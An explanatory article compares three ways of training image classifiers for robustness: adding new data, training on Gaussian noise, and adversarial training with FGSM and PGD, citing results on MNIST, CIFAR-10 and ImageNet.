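# More data, random noise or adversarial examples: comparing three ways of training for robustness

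## Three ways to enlarge a training set and how to compare them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture as a list of numbers and returns one label from a fixed set, such as "ship" or "frog". Most current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters by running labelled pictures through the network and correcting its errors. A trained network can be very accurate on ordinary pictures and still misclassify one that someone has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Such a picture is called an adversarial example if its correct label has not changed. A model is robust to the extent that it stays accurate when its inputs change in ways that don't affect the correct label.

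Three simple methods enlarge the training set. One adds in-distribution examples, which are new labelled pictures from the same source. Gaussian augmentation adds copies of the old pictures with random noise on top. Adversarial training adds copies altered so that the current model does badly on them, and makes new ones as the model changes. Adversarial training might work because the network trains on more inputs, because those inputs are perturbed, or because the method searches for the worst perturbation. Training the same network separately with each method can distinguish these explanations if the runs are otherwise alike, which is hard to achieve.

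### The three objectives

The test distribution is the source of the inputs that the finished classifier will meet, together with their correct labels. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with parameters θ does on input x with label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y, so it is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe ordinary training as the attempt to make the risk small, the risk being the average loss over the test distribution. Nobody can compute that average, so practitioners minimize the average over N training examples instead (empirical risk minimization). With M more examples from the same source, the objective is

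$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N+M}\sum_{i=1}^{N+M} L(\theta, x_i, y_i).$$

Only the number of training examples has changed. The formula includes no perturbed inputs, so any resulting robustness is a by-product of learning the task better.

Gaussian augmentation keeps the N examples and averages over a cloud of noisy versions of each:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\, L(\theta, x_i+\eta, y_i).$$

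Here η is a list of independent normal draws, one for each number in the picture, with standard deviation σ. The trainer usually draws a new η each time a picture is used. Other details vary between papers. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) tunes σ, clips the noisy picture to the valid pixel range and adds noise to only half of each batch, to protect accuracy on clean images. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, draw σ at random between zero and an upper limit, so their "σ = 0.4" refers to that limit and the average σ is 0.2.

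Adversarial training replaces the average over noise by a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make. This formula measures the change with the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number in the picture. The other common measure is the L2 norm, the straight-line length of the whole change. Min-max problems of this type have a long history in robust optimization, which Mądry and colleagues trace to the statistician Abraham Wald. They built their training method for neural networks on this one, and *Defense That Attacks* (2025) still adopts it from them. If noise stays within the budget, its average loss cannot exceed the maximum, so a low adversarial loss guarantees a low average loss on noise. The reverse does not follow, because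 a network can do well on nearly all the noise around a picture and still fail after a tiny change in one particular direction.

Noisy and adversarial copies both reuse old labels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compare adversarial training to requesting labels for new points, except that a rule supplies each label by copying it from the nearest known point. The copies add the assumption that the correct label stays the same near each known point. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, made this precise for noise by showing that training on noisy inputs amounts to adding a penalty on the network's steepness, built from its first derivatives. A new photograph of a frog from an unfamiliar angle adds information about frogs that no copy of the old photographs contains. *Improving Robustness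 using Generated Data* (2021) makes the same distinction and suggests that augmented views can improve robustness only to a limited extent because they stay close to the original picture.

The copied label can also be wrong. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*) showed attacked images to people in a small study and estimated that roughly 10% no longer fit their original label. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses, and the attacks had the standard budget of 8/255.

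### FGSM and PGD

For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so attacks approximate it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in one step. It runs the picture forward through the network to get the loss, then runs backward to get the gradient g, which records for every number in the picture how fast the loss rises as that number rises. It then raises each number by ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative:

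$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g).$$

Near x, the loss is roughly L + g·δ. If each coordinate can move by at most ε, this sum is largest when every coordinate moves the full ε in the direction that increases the loss. The sign of each gradient entry gives that direction, and the loss then rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries.

This straight-line approximation breaks down when the loss curves within the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) copes by taking small steps and looking again after each:

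1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every number by a small amount α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Wherever a number has strayed more than ε from its original value, put it back at the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, k times in all.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 and seven PGD steps of size 2, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. From this they argue that PGD is about the strongest attack that uses only gradients, though they concede that rare points with much higher loss may exist.

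The choice of attack also matters in training. At large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that narrow set and had no robustness against PGD. Adversarial training can therefore look useless when the real problem is a poor method of searching for adversarial examples.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed test inputs. Robust accuracy is accuracy when an attacker may change every test input within the budget. A network with high clean accuracy can have zero robust accuracy. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 95.01% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under 20-step PGD.

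Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. It is an upper limit on true robust accuracy, because a better attack can only lower the measured figure. For example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was 87.3% accurate on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

A defence can also score well through gradient masking, where adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer points towards them, so a search that follows the gradient misses them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some used operations that have no usable gradient, some randomized the network or its input at test time, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished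 or exploded. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training with PGD was not among the seven, and kept 47% accuracy under attack.

Athalye and colleagues also list five warning signs of obfuscated gradients: one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, attacks without access to the gradient beat attacks with it, random search finds errors that gradient search misses, a larger perturbation budget does not increase the success rate, and attacks with an unlimited budget do not always succeed. The absence of all five does not prove that a defence is free of the problem. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample and focuses on defences that inject random noise into the network. Gaussian augmentation, in the sense used above, adds noise only during training, so the finished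 classifier is deterministic and its gradient is not randomized in this way. A good FGSM score for a noise-trained network still needs to be confirmed with a PGD test.

Most damage to real pictures is not caused by an adversary. Changes such as blur, fog, compression and sensor noise are called common corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced test sets for them. ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, at five levels of severity, to a large collection of photographs, and CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 version. The score is an average over corruptions chosen without regard to the model, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation for that particular model.

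Ford and colleagues define both measures using the error set, the region of input space where the classifier is wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a randomly corrupted picture falls outside the error set. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a clean picture lies more than ε away from the error set. A sliver of errors within ε of every clean picture would barely lower corruption robustness but would reduce adversarial robustness to zero.

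Gaussian noise is one of the 15 test corruptions, and two others, shot noise and impulse noise, are similar to it. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions. Gaussian augmentation in effect does some of this, so the network's average is worth checking without the three noise categories.

### What the comparisons can separate

Comparing adversarial training with ordinary training cannot show what causes a difference between them, because adversarial training adds distinct inputs, perturbs them and searches for the perturbations all at once. Gaussian augmentation also adds perturbed inputs, but it chooses the perturbations at random instead of searching for them. Adding in-distribution examples involves neither perturbation nor search, but it supplies new labels, which noisy and adversarial copies do not.

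If robustness depends on the amount of data, new examples should raise robust accuracy about as much as an equal number of adversarial copies, and probably more, because they carry new information. If exposure to perturbation is enough, noisy copies should do nearly as well as adversarial ones. If searching for adversarial perturbations is essential, adversarial copies should clearly outperform noisy copies of the same pictures at the same perturbation size. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) found that adversarial training protected against attacks better than injecting noise into the network did, which gives some support to the importance of search for that kind of robustness.

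The explanations can all be true at once, which makes results harder to interpret. Extra data might help little on its own but a great deal when the network also trains on adversarial examples. This would be expected if robustness requires more examples than ordinary accuracy, as it does in theory for some simple models. The ranking of the methods may also depend on the test, with noise working best against corruptions and adversarial training against attacks. In that case, no one method is best for robustness in general, and a study that reports only one of the two measures will seem more conclusive than it is.

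### What has to match

A matched control is a comparison run that equals the method under test in all but one respect. Four quantities need attention.

**Distinct inputs.** CIFAR-10's training set provides 50,000 distinct inputs, however many times training repeats them. Adding fresh noise on every pass produces 5 million distinct inputs over 100 passes, but still only 50,000 human labels. To measure the benefit of each additional unique image, Bartoldson and colleagues generated up to 100 million synthetic images for each data source and aimed to use every image once. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) instead used 5,000 CIFAR-10 pictures to make one fixed adversarial set and one fixed Gaussian-noise set, both with the original labels. The two sets are unusually well matched, but the adversarial examples target a model that had already finished training, and they are not renewed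 as the new network learns, as they would be in adversarial training.

An **update** is one correction of the parameters, made after one small batch of examples. Adding data usually adds updates too, unless the trainer makes fewer passes over the training set.

**Compute.** Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward run through the network per update. PGD with k steps needs k more of these pairs before each update, so Shafahi and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly k + 1 times as much compute. Their timings for seven steps, 5,418 minutes against 780, give a factor of 6.9. Bartoldson and colleagues counted the operations for ten steps and got a factor of 9, while the k + 1 rule gives 11. A backward run takes about as much compute as two forward runs when it has to update the parameters, and about as much as one when it only has to change the picture. Their ordinary update therefore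 takes as much compute as three forward runs. The attack takes as much as 21, and their loss, which uses both clean and attacked images, adds six more, for a total of 27. Gaussian noise adds almost no compute.

New examples have no perturbation size, and the size of random noise depends on the norm used to measure it, as the conversion below shows.

It is impossible to equalize all four. With 50,000 pictures, seven-step PGD and equal numbers of updates, the adversarial run uses up to eight times the compute of the ordinary run. Giving the ordinary run eight times the updates equalizes the compute, but then it must either go through its pictures eight times as often or receive eight times as many. Shafahi and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the same backward pass for the picture and the parameters. They replay each batch several times and reduce the number of passes through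 the data to match. With eight replays, training took 785 minutes and reached 46.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, slightly above the 45.8% from seven-step PGD training. The number of updates and the compute now match ordinary training, though the network sees the same batch eight times in a row.

Which quantity to leave unmatched depends on the question. A test of whether the search for adversarial examples matters should hold the pictures, labels, updates and perturbation size fixed, so compute has to vary. Someone with a fixed budget who wants the most robust model should match compute and let the rest vary.

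Differences in network size and clean accuracy can also make a comparison misleading. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained with PGD collapsed and predicted the same class for every input, so a comparison on a small network may measure the network's capacity rather than the training method. Heavier noise tends to reduce clean accuracy, so *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) compares robustness only between networks with similar clean accuracy.

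### Converting ε into σ

A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 numbers in all, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The standard L∞ budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The longest perturbation within that budget moves every number by the full amount, so its L2 length is

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255} \approx 55.4\times 0.0314 \approx 1.74.$$

Gaussian noise has a typical L2 length of σ√n, where n is the number of coordinates, and in high dimensions nearly every draw has a length close to this. Ford and colleagues give a length of 5.54 for σ = 0.1. This seemingly mild noise is more than three times as long as any perturbation the attacker may use.

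For Gaussian noise to match the L2 norm of a full-size FGSM perturbation, σ would have to be 8/255. Its L∞ norm would still be larger, because about a third of normal draws fall more than one standard deviation from zero and so exceed the budget. At σ = 0.1, about three quarters of the 3,072 numbers exceed it. Noise that is randomly +ε or −ε for each number matches the FGSM perturbation in both norms, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it for the first noise controls.

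Perturbations of equal size can have very different effects on the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that zero-mean noise has, on average, no component along any fixed direction, including the gradient. Suppose all the gradient entries are equally large, which is the case that favours the attacker most. Random signs then typically change the loss √n, or about 55, times less than FGSM does with the same ε. Gaussian noise at σ = 0.1 is a longer vector than the FGSM perturbation, but it still changes the loss about 17 times less. To match FGSM, it would need σ ≈ 1.74, which is more than the whole range from black to white.

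## Adversarial examples against random noise of the same size on MNIST

The earliest comparisons of adversarial examples with random noise used MNIST, a dataset of grayscale images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. Even simple networks misclassify only about 2% of the test images.

### Noisy digits and fresh training data

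Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They looked for the smallest change to an image that makes a network assign a chosen wrong label. Their search minimizes a weighted sum of the length of the change and the loss for the wrong label, and adjusts the weighting until the label just flips. They report the size of the change as the root mean square change per pixel, which they call distortion and which can be compared directly with the standard deviation σ of Gaussian noise.

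For a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, adversarial examples with an average distortion of 0.065 reduced accuracy on the training digits to zero. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 caused no errors on those digits, and σ = 0.3 caused 4.3%. At σ = 1 the digits were hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. This noise is about 15 times as large as the adversarial distortion and causes about half as many errors. All of these networks were trained on clean digits, so the comparison covers noise only as an attack and doesn't show the effect of training on it.

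In the same paper, Szegedy and colleagues split the training set into two halves of 30,000 digits and trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other. All three had about 2% error on clean test digits, and the search found an adversarial version of every test digit for each network. The average distortion was 0.062 for a network trained on the first half and 0.058 for a network of the same design trained on the second. Replacing the whole training set with another sample from the same source therefore made practically no difference to how easy the network was to fool.

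Some adversarial examples also worked on networks trained on different data. At minimum distortion, examples made for a network trained on one half of the training data caused only 5% to 8% error on networks trained on the other half, against 2% to 3% for Gaussian noise of similar size. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes to a distortion of 0.1, the error rose to between 22% and 50%, while noise of that size still caused less than 3%. They infer that adversarial examples are not just a result of overfitting to a particular sample. That seems right, but the sample clearly matters, because the enlarged examples caused 96% to 98% error between the two networks trained on the same half.

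This experiment replaces data instead of adding to it, and the closest thing to a test of more data is an incidental comparison. When trained on the full set, the smaller network design had an average minimum distortion of 0.058, no better than with half the digits. The comparison is loose because that figure was measured on training digits and the figures for the halves on test digits.

### The first noise controls

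The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was too slow to run throughout training. FGSM was fast enough, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to train a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. They allowed each pixel to change by up to ε = 0.25. This is a large change, but a person can still read the digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is either black or white. The training loss gave equal weight to clean digits and to FGSM versions made against the current network. As controls, they trained a maxout network with random noise instead, either adding +0.25 or −0.25 to each pixel or drawing each change uniformly from between those values.

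| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Clean digits and FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Random ±0.25 per pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise from −0.25 to 0.25 | 90.4% | 97.8% |

FGSM training removed 71.5 percentage points of error, random signs removed 3.2, and uniform noise removed none. Random signs are the better control because they match the FGSM perturbation in both norms, whereas uniform noise is typically little more than half as long. Like FGSM copies, noisy copies add new inputs with old labels, so the extra inputs and the exposure to perturbations of this size can explain little of the gain, which leaves the direction of the perturbation as the main explanation.

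The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because Goodfellow and colleagues do not state the size of the noise-trained networks, when they stopped training them, or whether clean digits still made up half of the loss. Any of these details is very unlikely to account for a gap of nearly 70 points.

They also ran a smaller experiment on pictures of pure Gaussian noise, where the right response is to give no digit a probability above one half. An ordinary maxout network failed on 98.35% of these pictures. Training on such noise brought the error to zero, but changing a noise picture by a single FGSM step could still fool the network.

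Adversarial training also slightly improved accuracy on clean digits. With 240 units per layer, error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer mistakes on 10,000 digits. With 1,600 units per layer, error was 1.14% without adversarial training and averaged 0.782% over five runs with it, though Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the rule for when to stop training. They write that noise did not reproduce this benefit, but give no clean error for the noise-trained networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already reported a similar gain, from about 1.6% to below 1.2%, but only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and not just the picture.

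### Why direction matters so much

Take a single linear unit that computes a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, and let m be the average absolute size of a weight. The adversary moves each pixel by 0.25 in whichever direction raises the output, for a total shift of

$$0.25\times 784\times m = 196\,m.$$

With random signs, most of the pushes cancel. If all the weights have size m, the shift is the end point of a random walk with 784 steps of length 0.25m, and its typical size is

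$$0.25\times\sqrt{784}\times m = 7\,m.$$

If the weights are all the same size, the ratio is 28, the square root of the number of pixels. For the larger CIFAR-10 pictures it was 55. With unequal weights the ratio is somewhat smaller, about 22 if the weights follow a normal distribution, because a few large weights then dominate both sums.

Training draws new noise on every pass, but the noise still won't hit on a bad direction. To produce even half of the adversary's shift, the random signs would have to land 14 standard deviations from their average, which has a probability below 10⁻⁴². Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search for the hardest cases among the noisy inputs, and random sampling practically never finds these.

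By their formula, εmn for n inputs, the adversary's shift grows in proportion to n only if m stays fixed. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that designers usually give a unit with more inputs smaller starting weights, so m shrinks like 1/√n. The adversary's shift then grows like √n while the shift from random signs stays constant, so the ratio between them is still √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √n growth in vulnerability for most common network designs before training, and their experiments indicate that it persists afterwards.

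This argument does not require a deep network. For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied it with ε = 0.25 to a linear classifier that tells 3s from 7s, the error rose from 1.6% to 99%.

### What each method adds to the loss

The straight-line approximation behind FGSM leaves out the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient, as before, and H the table of the loss's second derivatives. For a small perturbation δ,

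$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+g\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta.$$

The largest possible g·δ under an L∞ budget is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under an L2 budget it is ε‖g‖₂, the budget times the length of the gradient. Mathematicians call the norm that appears on the gradient the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation. Training on an equal mixture of clean and FGSM examples therefore amounts, to first order, to minimizing

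$$L(x)+\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\|g\|_1,$$

as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove. The extra term penalizes steepness in the direction where the network is most vulnerable.

Now let δ be independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² for each pixel. The average of g·δ is zero, so the linear term vanishes and only the curvature survives:

$$\mathbb{E}\,L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

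Here σ² is ε² for random signs and ε²/3 for uniform noise. Halving the perturbation size halves the adversary's penalty but divides the noise term by four. The noise term can also be negative, in which case noise lowers the average loss. Where the loss is exactly linear, noise doesn't change the average loss, however steep the slope.

The penalty on steepness that Bishop found follows from this curvature term. Suppose the loss is the squared error ½(y − t)², where y is the network's output and t is the target. Its second derivative with respect to a pixel has two parts:

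$$\left(\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\right)^2+(y-t)\,\frac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

At the minimum of the loss, the output for each input equals the average target for that input, apart from a correction of order σ². The part containing y − t therefore averages out, and the noise term becomes a Tikhonov regularizer, a standard penalty that favours smooth functions, here by penalizing the squared first derivatives. For cross-entropy, Bishop obtains the same squared derivatives, each divided by y(1 − y). His result assumes small noise, a large data set and a network flexible enough to approximate the best possible function.

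Noise therefore penalizes steepness, but only very weakly. Consider a unit with 784 equal weights of 1/28 that turns its weighted sum into a probability p for the correct one of two classes. With ε = σ = 0.01, the full adversarial penalty is 0.28(1 − p), and the noise penalty is 0.00005p(1 − p), which is more than 5,000 times smaller.

These formulas assume small perturbations, so they are rough at ε = 0.25. At that size, the adversary can shift the same unit's weighted sum by 7, enough to turn a 97% probability for the correct class into 3%. The formulas also don't cover much larger Gaussian noise, so the derivation does not rule it out as a defence.

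Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, reported results consistent with noise acting as a weak smoothing penalty. They attacked MNIST networks with an optimized search like the one from 2013 and measured the average distortion needed to make the networks misclassify nearly every digit. Training with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 on the input raised that distortion from 0.087 to 0.095, and noise on every layer raised it to 0.099. Directly penalizing each layer's first derivatives raised it to 0.102. All three defences helped a little, but the attack still succeeded against them.

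### From digits to ImageNet

The 2014 result comes from a one-step attack on an easy data set. The experiment didn't include a network trained on additional real digits, so it can't be used to rank more data against the other two methods. MNIST is also unusual because rounding each pixel to black or white would undo any change of 0.25.

The choice of attack is the more serious weakness. FGSM examples made for the untreated network caused 19.6% error on the adversarially trained network, slightly more than the 17.9% caused by examples made for that network itself. This is a warning sign of gradient masking, so a many-step attack might have found considerably more errors.

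Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, repeated the noise controls with an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, the photograph collection from which ImageNet-C was made. They replaced half of each training batch with perturbed pictures, drawing the perturbation size ε at random up to 16/255. One control again used random signs, and the other used normal noise with standard deviation ε/2, cut off at ±ε. Besides FGSM, they tried a one-step attack that moves the picture towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. The table gives accuracy on clean pictures and under FGSM at three budgets.

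| Training | Clean | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| Normal noise | 76.6% | 38.3% | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |

As on MNIST, noise training did not help on this much harder data set. Accuracy under attack was two to five points lower than with clean training. This gap is larger than the choice of test images would explain, though variation between training runs may account for part of it.

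The FGSM row looks too good, since the network is more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues call the cause label leaking. FGSM computes the perturbation from the correct label in such a regular way that the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. They found the same effect in the MNIST network from 2014, but even at ε = 0.3, where leaking was worst, it affected only 79 of the 10,000 test digits, too few to explain the drop from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with the least likely class as the target avoids leaking, so that row is the fairer one to compare with noise.

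Many-step attacks undo most of the apparent success. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on least-likely-class examples, then attacked it with a many-step version of the same attack. At ε = 16/255 its accuracy was 1.5%, against 0.7% for an ordinary network. Under an iterated form of FGSM its accuracy was 23.2%, slightly below the ordinary network's 25.9%. They also tried training on many-step examples, but it didn't help. Mądry and colleagues succeeded with PGD on CIFAR-10 a year later, so the failure does not extend to adversarial training in general.

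These early comparisons show that training with random noise as large as the attacker's perturbation doesn't protect even against a weak attack. One-step adversarial training does protect against that attack, but not necessarily against stronger ones.

Adversarial training also affected clean accuracy differently on ImageNet, lowering it by a little under one point. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training acts as a regularizer, which helps a network that overfits a small data set but hurts a network that underfits a large one.

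### Noise as an ingredient of single-step training

One-step training remained attractive because it takes much less compute than PGD, and noise helped repair it. FGSM-trained networks can suddenly start failing against many-step attacks in the middle of training, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. An earlier remedy, RS-FGSM, starts from a random point within the budget, takes an FGSM step and then clips the total change back to the budget. It works at moderate budgets but fails at larger ones.

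de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, use more noise and leave out the clipping. Their method, N-FGSM, works as follows:

1. Add uniform noise between −k and k to each number in the picture, usually with k = 2ε.
2. Take a full FGSM step of size ε from the noisy picture.
3. Train on the result, even where the total change exceeds ε.

When the noise is large, clipping can cancel much of the adversarial step, leaving a mostly random perturbation. Without clipping, every example contains the full step.

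On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a network trained with plain FGSM had 0.0% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. N-FGSM reached 48.1% with the same number of gradient computations, and training with ten-step PGD reached 51.3%. RS-FGSM reached 46.1% at ε = 8/255 but fell to zero at 10/255. Uniform noise without the FGSM step gave some protection at very small values of ε but little at larger ones.

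Size alone does not seem to explain the improvement. An N-FGSM perturbation is typically about 1.5 times as long as an FGSM perturbation, but FGSM training with a budget 1.5 times as large also ended at 0.0%. de Jorge and colleagues point instead to the shape of the loss. After catastrophic overfitting, the loss has a sharp peak along the FGSM direction, so a full step lands beyond the worst point and no longer produces a hard example. In their plots, N-FGSM networks have no such peak. This agrees with the curvature term derived above, because noise discourages sharp bends in the loss and FGSM is accurate only where the loss is nearly straight. The agreement is suggestive at best, because noise of twice the attacker's budget is much too large for the small-perturbation formula to be reliable.

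## Gaussian noise as a rival to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The early controls used noise about as large as the attacker's perturbation. Ford and colleagues trained networks on much larger Gaussian noise and compared them with an adversarially trained network. They expected this noise to help for a geometric reason. If a network misclassifies even a small share of the noisy copies of a picture, and its decision boundary is roughly flat, then it must also misclassify some pictures very close to the clean one. Adversarial examples then need no special explanation, and reducing the network's errors on noisy pictures should move the nearest adversarial examples further from the clean picture.

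### From an error rate to a distance

Take a clean picture x₀ that a linear classifier gets right. The points it gets wrong form a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at some distance d. Let u be the vector of length one that points from x₀ straight at the boundary. The classifier gets a noisy copy x₀ + η wrong when u·η is at least d. The entries of η are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, so u·η is also normal with standard deviation σ, however many pixels there are. The error rate μ is therefore

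$$\mu = P(u\cdot\eta\ge d)=\Phi(-d/\sigma),\qquad\text{so}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below t.

Suppose the classifier errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of 0.23. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 away from the clean one, about 24 times as far. In three dimensions the nearest error would still be 0.23 away, but the typical noisy point would be only 0.17 away, because the length of the noise depends on the number of dimensions.

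An L∞ attacker can move the picture towards the boundary by changing all its numbers at once. If the entries of u are equally large, changing each number by little more than 1/255 covers the distance of 0.23.

Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on real ones. For each test picture, they found the σ that produced a 1% error rate and used PGD to look for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the line for a linear classifier, whether the network had ordinary, noise or adversarial training. The adversarially trained network departed most from the line, with errors further away than the formula predicts. Noise training raised the σ that a network tolerated more than adversarial training did, but raised the distance to the nearest error less. PGD can miss the nearest error, so the true distances may be shorter.

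One ImageNet picture, of a panda, shows how the formula can fail. At σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies as a miniature poodle, from which the formula estimates that the nearest error is at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at the poodle class found an error at 0.189, roughly in line with the estimate. But an attack free to choose any wrong class found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the estimated distance.

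### What holds for every classifier

A theorem known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let E be any error set that noisy copies of x₀ hit with probability μ, and let x be one such copy. For every distance r,

$$P\big(d(x,E)\le r\big)\;\ge\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

A half-space gives equality, so among error sets with the same μ, it puts the fewest noisy copies within r of an error. Setting r to −σΦ⁻¹(μ), the distance from the linear case, makes the right-hand side Φ(0), or one half. So if μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For any classifier with 1% error at σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23.

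This proves that noisy pictures have adversarial examples nearby, but not that the clean picture does. A classifier could err only on points more than 5.71 away from x₀. About 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 would be that far away. The typical noisy copy would be about 0.17 from an error, as the inequality requires, while the clean picture would be 5.71 from one. Showing that errors are also close to the clean picture requires the extra assumption that the boundary is roughly flat, which only experiments can support.

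Ford and colleagues also measured the distances from noisy pictures, running 200 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 noisy copies per test picture. All five of their networks were already close to the theoretical limit, so a network can hardly become more robust around noisy pictures except by making fewer errors in noise. They attribute most of the gain from adversarial training around noisy pictures to this reduction in errors.

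### Common corruptions on CIFAR-10

For the CIFAR-10-C comparison, they used the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues had published but trained their own networks on noise, so the training recipes may differ in more than the perturbation. The averages leave out the Gaussian noise test, which would favour noise training most directly. The table groups the remaining 15 corruptions and gives each group's average accuracy in percent.

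| Corruptions | Ordinary | Adversarial | Noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speckle, shot and impulse noise | 58.5 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| Five kinds of blur | 74.6 | 81.8 | 76.5 |
| Fog and contrast | 91.3 | 74.9 | 65.2 |
| Snow, brightness, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | 82.7 | 84.4 | 88.1 |
| All 15 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Raising σ to 0.4 lowered the overall figure to 74.7%, below that of ordinary training. The resulting network did worse than the σ = 0.1 network even on speckle and shot noise, and scored only 41.5% on contrast.

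Adversarial and noise training nearly tied overall, but their results differed widely by type of corruption. Noise training was ahead by ten points on noise, while adversarial training was ahead on every kind of blur. Most of the improvement on blur came from glass blur, where ordinary training scored 51.1% and both rivals about 80%. On defocus and motion blur, ordinary training was slightly better than either. Without the three noise categories, the averages were 80.7% for ordinary training, 81.8% for adversarial training and 79.4% for noise training, so nearly all of the overall gain came from corruptions that resemble the noise in training.

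Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, repeated the comparison and got 77% for ordinary training, 81% for adversarial training and 83% for noise. The noise figure is about two points higher than before, so the earlier gap of 0.3 points between noise and adversarial training is weak evidence that either is better. Without the noise categories, the three methods are again within about a point of each other.

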